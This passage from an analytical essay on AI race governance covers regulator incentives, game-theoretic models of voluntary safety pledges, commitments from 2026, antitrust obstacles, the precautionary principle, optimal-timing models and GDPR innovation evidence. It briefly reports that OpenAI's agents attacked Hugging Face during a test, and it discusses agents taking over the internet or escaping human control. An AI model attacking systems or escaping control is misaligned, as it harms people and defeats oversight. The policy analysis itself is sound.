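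If users can't tell good regulators from bad ones, a regulator gets its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, and it saves money by not enforcing them. In the long run, therefore, no regulator enforces the rules, however severe the official punishment for developers. Rewarding regulators for catching offenders can produce cycles, for the same reason that bounties fail. Once enforcement makes developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing and unsafe products return.

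The result changes if users can see a regulator's record and adopt products only when it is good. A lax regulator then saves the 0.5 that enforcement costs but loses funding worth 4, so regulators enforce the rules, developers comply and users adopt the products. This depends on a low cost of enforcement. When Alalawi and colleagues raise it to 5, more than the funding is worth, regulators stop enforcing unless they receive a large extra reward for catching offenders. Users who check the record then reject products that would have benefited them even without precautions, so innovation suffers even though no rule forbids those products.

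Governments could lower that cost by building their own expertise or subsidising good evaluators. Alalawi and colleagues also suggest that evaluators register their tests in advance, so that outsiders can judge how thorough they were. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking less often. It finds that if users rely on a good record and stop checking altogether, companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

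Even very attentive users look after their own interests first. A company that buys a reliable system for writing advertisements has little reason to care whether the same system helps strangers commit fraud. User pressure can keep a regulator's judgments of product quality honest, but someone else has to make the regulator take into account the harm to people who never chose to use the product.

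## Voluntary commitments: what would make them hold

Penalising every shortcut can deter developers from taking worthwhile risks, and regulators often can't tell which risks are worthwhile. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes leaving part of that judgment to developers. In their model, developers choose whether to pledge to take precautions, and only those who break a pledge are penalised.

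### Five strategies

The model uses the short race from earlier sections, with two developers and a speed advantage of 1.5. Before the race, each developer decides whether to pledge safety, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer who stays out can skip precautions openly without penalty. There are five strategies.

| Strategy | Pledges? | If the rival pledges too | If no pledge takes effect | Punishes a broken pledge? |
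|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing pledger** | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| **Lenient pledger** | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| **Open risk-taker** | No | – | Unsafe | No |
| **Independent safe developer** | No | – | Safe | No |

When a punishing pledger sees a rival break its pledge, it slows that rival down and loses some speed itself, while a lenient pledger leaves punishment to others. Both skip precautions when a rival refuses to pledge. The scheme depends on this response, although it looks like a poor way to promote safety.

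### Why pledges spread where they are useful

Suppose a population contains only punishing pledgers and open risk-takers. Two pledgers take precautions and share the prize. If a pledger meets a risk-taker, no pledge takes effect, so both skip precautions and tie. Counting in half-prizes, a pledger gets 1 against its own type and s(1 − p_r) against a risk-taker. A risk-taker gets s(1 − p_r) against either. Pledgers are therefore risk-dominant when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which gives

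**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

This is the group threshold, or 0.33 here, so pledgers beat open risk-takers exactly where safety is better for the developers as a group.

| Setback risk | Each of two pledgers gets | Each gets if either is a risk-taker | Pledger's total | Risk-taker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 60 |

An ordinary safe developer scores only 50 at a risk of 0.6. A pledger does better because it doesn't give an unsafe rival an easy win. If pledgers took precautions with everyone, they would beat open risk-takers only when the risk exceeds 0.78, as in ordinary competition.

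Han and colleagues also calculate the long-run mix of all five strategies. Open risk-takers are most common in the innovation zone, and punishing pledgers are most common in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, most developers take precautions without pledging.

Voluntary commitments appeal to regulators because nobody has to estimate the setback risk or the speed advantage before making a rule. But developers still need a way to find out which choice is more profitable. If few setbacks have happened yet, staying out will look more profitable than it is.

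### When punishment is weak

Cheats, who sign the pledge but skip the precautions, are more dangerous to pledgers than open risk-takers are, because pledgers take precautions whenever their rival has signed. Without a penalty, the cheat then wins the whole prize, and cheats beat pledgers at any risk below 0.78. That range includes the entire dilemma zone, which is the only range where the pledge is needed.

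Punishment works on cheats as it did on unsafe developers in the previous section. If it slows both sides by 1, pledgers who punish win only above a risk of 0.60. If it slows the cheat by 1 but the punisher by only 0.3, pledgers who punish win at any risk. Unlike in the previous section, the second penalty can't suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, because it doesn't apply to developers who never pledged. The condition above doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so a regulator could make it harsh without knowing how risky the technology is.

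As before, even a harsh penalty does not end unsafe development permanently. Lenient pledgers can replace punishing ones by chance, which lets cheats spread. Open risk-takers can then replace the cheats, also by chance. Punishing pledgers return by outcompeting the open risk-takers.

Han and colleagues get similar results when an institution punishes the cheats without slowing the pledgers. The penalty has to cancel the time that cheating saves. With a speed advantage of 1.5, cutting a cheat's speed by 0.25 lowers the risk threshold only from 0.78 to 0.73. Cutting it by slightly more than 0.5 makes the cheat finish second, and pledgers then win at any level of risk.

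### What the model takes for granted

The model covers only pairs of developers. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave broadly the same way, but the results depend heavily on what happens when a developer refuses to sign. Suppose ten developers compete at a setback risk of 0.6. If all ten pledge and keep their word, each gets 10 per round. If one refuses and the pledge lapses for everyone, each gets 6. If the other nine must still keep their pledge, the one who refused gets 60 and they get nothing. A pledge among many developers therefore needs a clause that releases the signatories when an important rival stays out, but this also lets one company undo the whole agreement.

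Pledgers in the model also detect a breach after a single round. An institution might take longer to discover it, then cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to complete 100 steps. A cheat caught after 50 rounds has completed 75 steps and needs another 50 rounds for the last 25, so the two tie. If the institution takes longer than 50 rounds to discover the breach, the cheat wins despite the penalty.

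Nobody in the model punishes an honest developer by mistake. Real inspectors might, and a harsh penalty could then discourage careful companies from signing.

Another limitation is that developers decide whether to pledge based on what they themselves could lose. In the earlier example, where the harm to outsiders from a disaster was ten times the value of the prize, safety was best for society above a risk of 0.04, but pledgers still did better than open risk-takers only above 0.33. At a risk of 0.1, companies would not pledge, and a scheme that never punishes non-pledgers would leave the public unprotected.

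### Four commitments from 2026

In 2026, AI companies and their staff made or called for several public commitments. The model's assumptions help show how much each commitment could achieve, although none was designed to follow the model.

| | Who signed | What they promised | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff letter**, July | 1,134 employees of AI companies | Nothing; they made a request to the US government | Nobody | None | No |
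| **Leaders' calls**, September | No joint text; the heads of four companies spoke in favour | Only Anthropic made a specific promise, to admit evaluators | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Bad publicity | Proposed, not promised |
| **White House Accord**, September | Six companies and President Trump | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Company staff and outside auditors | No penalty | No |
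| **Paris Call**, November | Six countries and ten companies | Tests, shutdown mechanisms and warnings about incidents | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Bad publicity | No |

*Pacing the Frontier*, a staff letter published on 28 July, asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter could not bind anyone, but it addressed a gap, since a pledge about speed is hard to enforce if nobody can measure speed.

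In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow down for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face during a test. A similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day on the need to slow down.

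Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

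On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

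The Accord at first had no dates. On 3 December, the companies and the president's AI task force agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. A company will face no penalty for missing the deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Companies therefore have to hire auditors before agreeing on the minimum standards those auditors will apply.

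Both companies and governments signed the Paris Call of 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among those promising shutdown mechanisms. France and Canada signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories also promised to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the Call was too weak.

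### Would anyone see a breach, and would it matter?

Anthropic's evaluators come closest to making breaches visible, as Fudenberg and Koh's model requires. They are supposed to examine how the company trains its AI models as well as the finished products, so they could notice a race that had not yet reached the market. They would also report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its commitments. In the two-firm model, this kind of observation can make restraint possible between firms that would otherwise race in secret. But both firms have to be visible, and Anthropic can give evaluators access only to its own work.

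The Accord covers more companies but gives rivals less information about whether others are complying. Its auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so a competitor would not automatically learn of a breach. The company also hires the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Bova and colleagues worried about in private regulators.

Even a breach that everyone could see might have few consequences. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

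A bad report could still hurt a company by alarming customers, investors or staff. Amodei says that job candidates who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice have often made rivals more interested in adopting it. Such pressure may lead companies to adopt easy precautions, but it is less likely to restrain a company in a short race.

The promises may also be too weak to change the race. The Accord commits companies to fixing what the auditors find, but it does not set a pace for development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

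An advantage of promises that require little is that companies can keep them while a rival stays out. Staying out of the Paris Call does Google and Meta little harm and gives them little advantage over its signatories. But if the promise were to limit speed, OpenAI and Anthropic would have strong reasons to insist that Google sign too, as the example with ten developers suggests.

### The antitrust problem

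A voluntary commitment to slow AI development could break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to delay better products leave their customers with less choice, even if their aim is safety. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

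Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Companies can legally decide to slow down independently, so the case depends partly on whether the leaders did more than express similar opinions.

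This creates a problem for anyone trying to escape a stag hunt. The most useful thing a company can say is that it will slow down if its rivals do, but that is also the statement that sounds most like an offer to make a deal. A company can protect itself legally by promising restraint whatever its rivals do, but it would then be the safe developer that loses to an unsafe one.

Antitrust law could penalise enforcement of the pledge as well as the pledge itself. The punishers in the model could slow a cheat by refusing to share staff or knowledge with it. If real competitors jointly refused to deal with another company, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

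Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court did not accept this as a reason to suppress competition. AI companies would present different facts, but they could not assume that a judge would weigh the risk of catastrophe against consumer choice.

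Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can warn each other about a dangerous flaw without limiting what they sell, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models would restrict competition directly, so it needs legal protection much more.

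Critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structuring safety talks without an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

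Guidance could encourage useful talks by listing the exchanges that authorities consider harmless. But it would not stop customers from suing, as they did in the September case. An exemption passed by Congress could give firmer protection, but companies might use a broad one to keep prices high or keep new competitors out. A narrow exemption could cover specified safety measures, require a government official to attend the talks, and expire after a few years.

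A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law do not need to agree with one another. American antitrust law also generally protects their right to ask the government for such a law.

### Whom do the pledges protect?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting a company that is winning the race set its pace. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and Karpf argues that its moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's planned public share offering.

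Amodei's own case for coordination gives this objection some support. In September, he wrote that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. The commitment model doesn't include this effect, because its developers start level and two safe ones share the prize equally. If one company is far enough ahead to win whenever both take precautions, its rival gets nothing by keeping the pledge and can win only by taking a risk. So even a leader who sincerely wants a slowdown may be offering terms that a rival has no reason to accept.

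Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that it wants binding rules as well as promises. In November, he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader measures to pace development. Such a law would constrain Anthropic too. Its details would determine whether it protected the leading companies. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would leave smaller companies free to catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would help the companies that could afford it.

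A slowdown could be good for the public even if self-interest motivates it. In the earlier models, a short race is usually safer with fewer competitors, although those models leave out high prices and a lack of choice. The critics' concern is therefore strongest for a pledge that restricts newcomers without limiting the leaders' speed.

The other complaint is that promises take the place of laws. When the companies signed the Accord, Trump said that they should police themselves. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety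 pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). A signing ceremony can relieve this public pressure without changing what the companies do.

A voluntary commitment can also prepare the way for a law. The Accord's signatories accepted that governments might eventually make its measures law. By then, companies would have internal teams, auditors would have some experience and officials would know which standards worked. That argument is reasonable if the voluntary period produces evidence and then ends. So far, the Accord has deadlines for hiring auditors but none for deciding whether the promises should become law.

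A government could also enforce promises without requiring anyone to make them. Han and colleagues suggest using contracts to make safety pledges binding, and note that authorities can sometimes use laws against deceptive business practices to enforce voluntary standards. To deter companies from breaking a pledge at a setback risk of 0.6, the penalty would have to exceed about 13 per cent of the prize, by the calculation in the previous section, or roughly $130 billion if the prize were worth a trillion dollars. Companies would probably think much harder before signing a pledge backed by a penalty that large, and those that refused would at least have made their position public.

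## Regulating before the risk is known

Under voluntary pledges, developers judge how dangerous a technology is, but a government that writes a binding law has to make that judgment itself, often before the evidence exists. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the possible example of schools adopting chatbots, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

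This adds to the "evidence dilemma" from the first section, because a government that waits for proof may also lose the power to act. The problem is worse in a short race, where a developer may win the prize before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

### Better safe than sorry?

The precautionary principle is the best-known advice for such cases, but its versions differ on what to do. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) arranges them from weak to strong. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists issued the stronger Wingspread Declaration, which covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

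Under the weak version, a government could require safety tests before anyone had shown that AI models help people build weapons. Under the strictest versions, it would keep a model off the market until the developer showed that it posed no appreciable risk. Intermediate versions demand a margin of safety or the best available precautions.

Sunstein accepts the weak version but thinks the strong one gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some plausible risk and would therefore be forbidden. An AI system that detects cancer, for example, endangers patients in some ways if it is allowed and in others if it is banned. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. They feel losses more than missed gains, for instance, and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones. In practice, governments are precautionary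 about some risks and relaxed about others. When Sunstein was writing, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version only shifts the burden of proof and doesn't ignore trade-offs or demand zero risk. Companies would have to study the dangers of their products before anyone was hurt. This answers the charge of paralysis, but the regulator still has to decide how much proof is enough.

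Defenders of precaution also reply that the principle is paralysing only if the risks on each side are alike. A government that wrongly bans a useful system can lift the ban next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe that kills everyone. That is a good reason to lean towards caution when the possible harm is permanent and enormous. How far to lean still depends on the probabilities, because patients who die while waiting for a treatment are also a permanent loss, and almost any activity could lead to disaster in some far-fetched story.

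### How sure does a regulator have to be?

The short-race model can illustrate such a judgment with an example in which safe development is worth 1 and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. A regulator doesn't know whether the setback risk is 0.2, in the innovation zone, or 0.6, in the dilemma zone. Competition leads all developers to choose unsafe development in both cases, so a rule that enforces safety would change what they do whichever risk is the true one.

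| | Setback risk 0.2 | Setback risk 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe development is worth** | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 |
| **Safe development is worth** | 1 | 1 |
| **A rule changes welfare by** | −0.2 | +0.4 |

Let *q* be the chance that the riskier case is true. The rule is worth having when 0.4*q* is more than 0.2(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one third. The regulator can therefore act even while thinking that the rule will probably be unnecessary. But it would be over-regulation here to set a burden of proof so strict that the rule stayed in place even if *q* were 1 per cent.

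Harm to outsiders lowers the threshold, because it makes the rule more valuable in the riskier case and less harmful in the milder one. If a disaster harms outsiders by half the value of the prize, the rule is worth having when *q* is above one eighth. If the harm equals the full value of the prize, the rule does no net harm even in the milder case, so any chance of the riskier one is enough to justify it. The original threshold also depends on the model's generous credit for speed. If only the total winnings from a single race count, unsafe development is worth 0.8 or 0.4, and the rule is better in both cases.

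The chance to learn can raise or lower the figure. Suppose the decision covers ten years and one year is enough to find out which case is true.

| What produces the evidence | Could a later rule still make developers safe? | Start with a rule if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 33% |
| The passage of time | Yes | 33% |
| The passage of time | No | 5% |
| Unsafe development only | Yes | 83% |

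In the third row, a one-year rule loses 0.2 once if the technology is fairly safe. If it is dangerous, the rule prevents a loss of 0.4 a year for ten years, because developers would otherwise be stuck with bad habits. In the last row, a year without the rule loses 0.4 once if the technology is dangerous but gains 0.2 a year for ten years if it is fairly safe. The same uncertainty can therefore justify either a rule or a trial, depending on where the evidence comes from and whether mistakes are reversible.

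### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman's model is close to the third row. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Suppose there is an even chance that one is coming and, if so, it arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is still to come has fallen to 27 per cent, and after twenty to 12 per cent. Society should therefore adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage, and extend it to others as confidence grows.

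Faster progress in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. For example, a sector might produce 100 a year with the old technology and 120 with the new one, and suffer damage of 240 a year after a disaster. Its old technology grows by 1 per cent a year, society discounts the future at 5 per cent, the disaster rate is 10 per cent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the sector can't switch back. If the new technology grows by 3 per cent a year, the paper's formula implies that the sector should adopt it once the probability that a disaster is coming is below 4.7 per cent. If it grows by 4 per cent, that threshold drops to 2.8 per cent. Faster growth increases the damage a disaster would do later. It also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less.

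In the model, private companies adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector can correct this. Where such taxes aren't feasible, a government can still improve the outcome by banning the technology in the most vulnerable sectors until the risk is low enough.

The case for delaying adoption rests on the assumption that a year without harm teaches people as much about the risk when few sectors use the technology as when many do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024) instead considers the case where people learn about harms by using AI. Faster adoption then tends to be better, especially if people can reverse it, because it reveals problems sooner.

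Both assumptions fit some kinds of AI. A company that tries hiring software on a few hundred applicants can find out whether it is biased and stop using it if it is. But nobody should try to learn by experience whether a system would escape human control, because if it did, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.

### How much risk is progress worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should stop using an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction. A planner chooses how long to run the AI, given a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich.

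A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worthwhile until people value a year of life at more than ten times their annual consumption, because a 1 per cent chance of extinction then outweighs a 10 per cent gain in consumption. Suppose they start by valuing it at six times. If each doubling of income is worth as much to them as the last, they reach ten times after 40 years, having accepted a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that period. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, they reach ten times after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance.

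The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer, since they are then risking their lives for longer ones. The basic model is limited because it assumes the annual risk never changes, so a pause can't make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds safety progress to the model. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

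*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on how superintelligent AI could lengthen people's lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks such an AI might cure ageing and disease. He therefore sees building it as more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette. If people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, and a successful launch would raise this to 1,400, launching immediately increases life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent.

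That compares launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the danger over time, delaying the launch may be better than either. The next table applies Bostrom's basic formula to a system that has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if its developers launch it today.

| Risk falls each year by | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
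| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays are best when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after developers have built a dangerous system but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for between a few months and a few years.

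These results depend on counting only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and an analysis that gave them much weight could favour far longer delays. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgment would have to consider other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent".

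Average life expectancy is also a doubtful guide even for people alive today. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, killing 96 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be acceptable, which hardly anyone would accept. An average also doesn't show the conflict over who should bear the risk, since the old and ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy.

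In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A system that could have arrived in 2027 would then arrive 13 years later. Under Bostrom's basic formula, that delay would be best if, for example, the initial risk were about 73 per cent and fell by 10 per cent a year. Supporters and opponents of the delay could disagree even if they valued the same things, because nobody knows the initial risk or how fast it would fall.

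### When nobody knows how fast safety improves

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the pace of safety research as the main uncertainty. A regulator wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a set ceiling. It also wants to promise that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late, because a foreign rival might catch up. The scenario again uses the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 per cent a month for three companies combined.

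Without safety research, the final AI model's hazard would be about 57 times too high, so it has to halve nearly six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The total is 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, 30 months is too short, and no rule can ensure that the model meets both the deadline and the safety limit.

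Gan also finds a policy that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. A lab spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it needs only an eighth of that power to keep to the path, instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69 per cent productivity, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months and so lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, it can use a milder version under which customers lose only 4.1 per cent, so better evidence about safety research reduces the loss needed for the guarantee.

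A ceiling on danger delays development for longer if safety research proves less productive than assumed. In the version Gan simulates, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if the research is half as productive. A rule that fixes how labs divide their computing power keeps the timetable the same, but the level of danger changes. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule of this kind that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer.

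The year of safety research helps only if its lessons still apply to later, more capable models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the policy would fail even at the assumed productivity. An even bigger practical problem is that no one knows how to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, which a ceiling requires. Risk also accumulates under a monthly limit. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, although the policies in the scenario stay well below the ceiling for most of that time.

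### Rules that change with the evidence

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence of harm, with research when the evidence is weak, public disclosure when it is stronger, and controls when it is stronger still. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal argument for a rule of this kind. In their model, a regulator limits how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the limit as information arrives, both from using the technology and from waiting. The company may scale up more slowly than the limit allows.

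The regulator does not need to know what the company knows. In the model, the company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly. So if the company still stays below the limit, it must have seen a reason for caution that would also persuade society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the company privately learns. Among rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

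That argument assumes there is only one company. In a short race, a company that has seen something alarming may still go right up to the limit, because slowing down would let a rival win. The regulator could then no longer rely on what the company knows and would have to set the limit more carefully. The model also leaves out companies that are too cautious because most of the benefit would go to others, and a limit can't make those companies go faster.

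One of the simpler versions of an adaptive rule that governments and companies can use is a capability trigger, which applies a requirement only when testing shows that a model has a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. Developers of harmless systems then avoid most of the cost, and nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive. But the test has to produce a clear result in time, and Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons did not do so in May 2025. In Gan's scenario, AI makes the first half of its progress during the takeoff in 15 months and the second half in three, so a trigger at the halfway point would leave only three months to respond before the takeoff ends.

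A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Staged release means offering a system to a small group first and widening access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing progressively larger versions over several months. Both methods suit the case in the last row of the earlier table, where only use reveals the risk and people can still stop. They work less well for harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, or only after years. Neither protects against a system that is already dangerous inside the company. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

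Rules can become as hard to change as the technologies they govern. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes "ossification", in which rulemaking procedures become so burdensome that agencies can't or won't update their rules. Bostrom similarly worries that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so the people who want to keep it have to make their case again.

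An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at the evidence. Many surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made most of them permanent. An AI rule might instead expire just as the danger peaked, particularly if companies had used the time to buy more computing power. To reduce that risk, a legislature could keep the rule in force until an independent review was complete, set a deadline for the review, and require companies to give the reviewers their test results.

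## Does regulation stifle innovation? What has been measured

A regulator who has to act before anyone knows the risk can at least look at how earlier rules affected innovation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation may mean any of four things, and each affects an AI race differently.

| Effect | Example | Consequence for a race |
|---|---|---|
| **Less innovation** | A company drops a product and nobody else makes it | Society loses the product and any harm it would have done |
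| **Slower innovation** | A product arrives six months late | Safety work gets more time, but only if development slows as well as sales |
| **Innovation elsewhere** | A start-up moves from Berlin to Boston | The race goes on under different rules |
| **A change of direction** | Researchers look for methods that need less personal data | Precautions may become cheaper |

Several researchers have also measured whether small companies suffer more than large ones.

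Most of the evidence on digital technology concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they have to document how they use it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR is not a safety law, so it is only a rough guide to what AI rules would cost. But it has a clear starting date, which lets economists compare Europe with other places before and after that date.

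### Apps that disappeared

The most alarming figures come from the Google Play Store for Android apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018. Roughly 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR enforcement began, compared with the usual 100,000. Developers launched 47 per cent fewer apps after the law took effect.

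The apps that vanished accounted for only about 3 per cent of use, so the missing launches matter more. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the 47 per cent fall in launches overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose 32 per cent of the value they get from apps. This loss is smaller than the fall in launches because the remaining apps can partly replace the missing ones.

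Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of these apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced new technical requirements, then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, had no similar drop in its number of apps.

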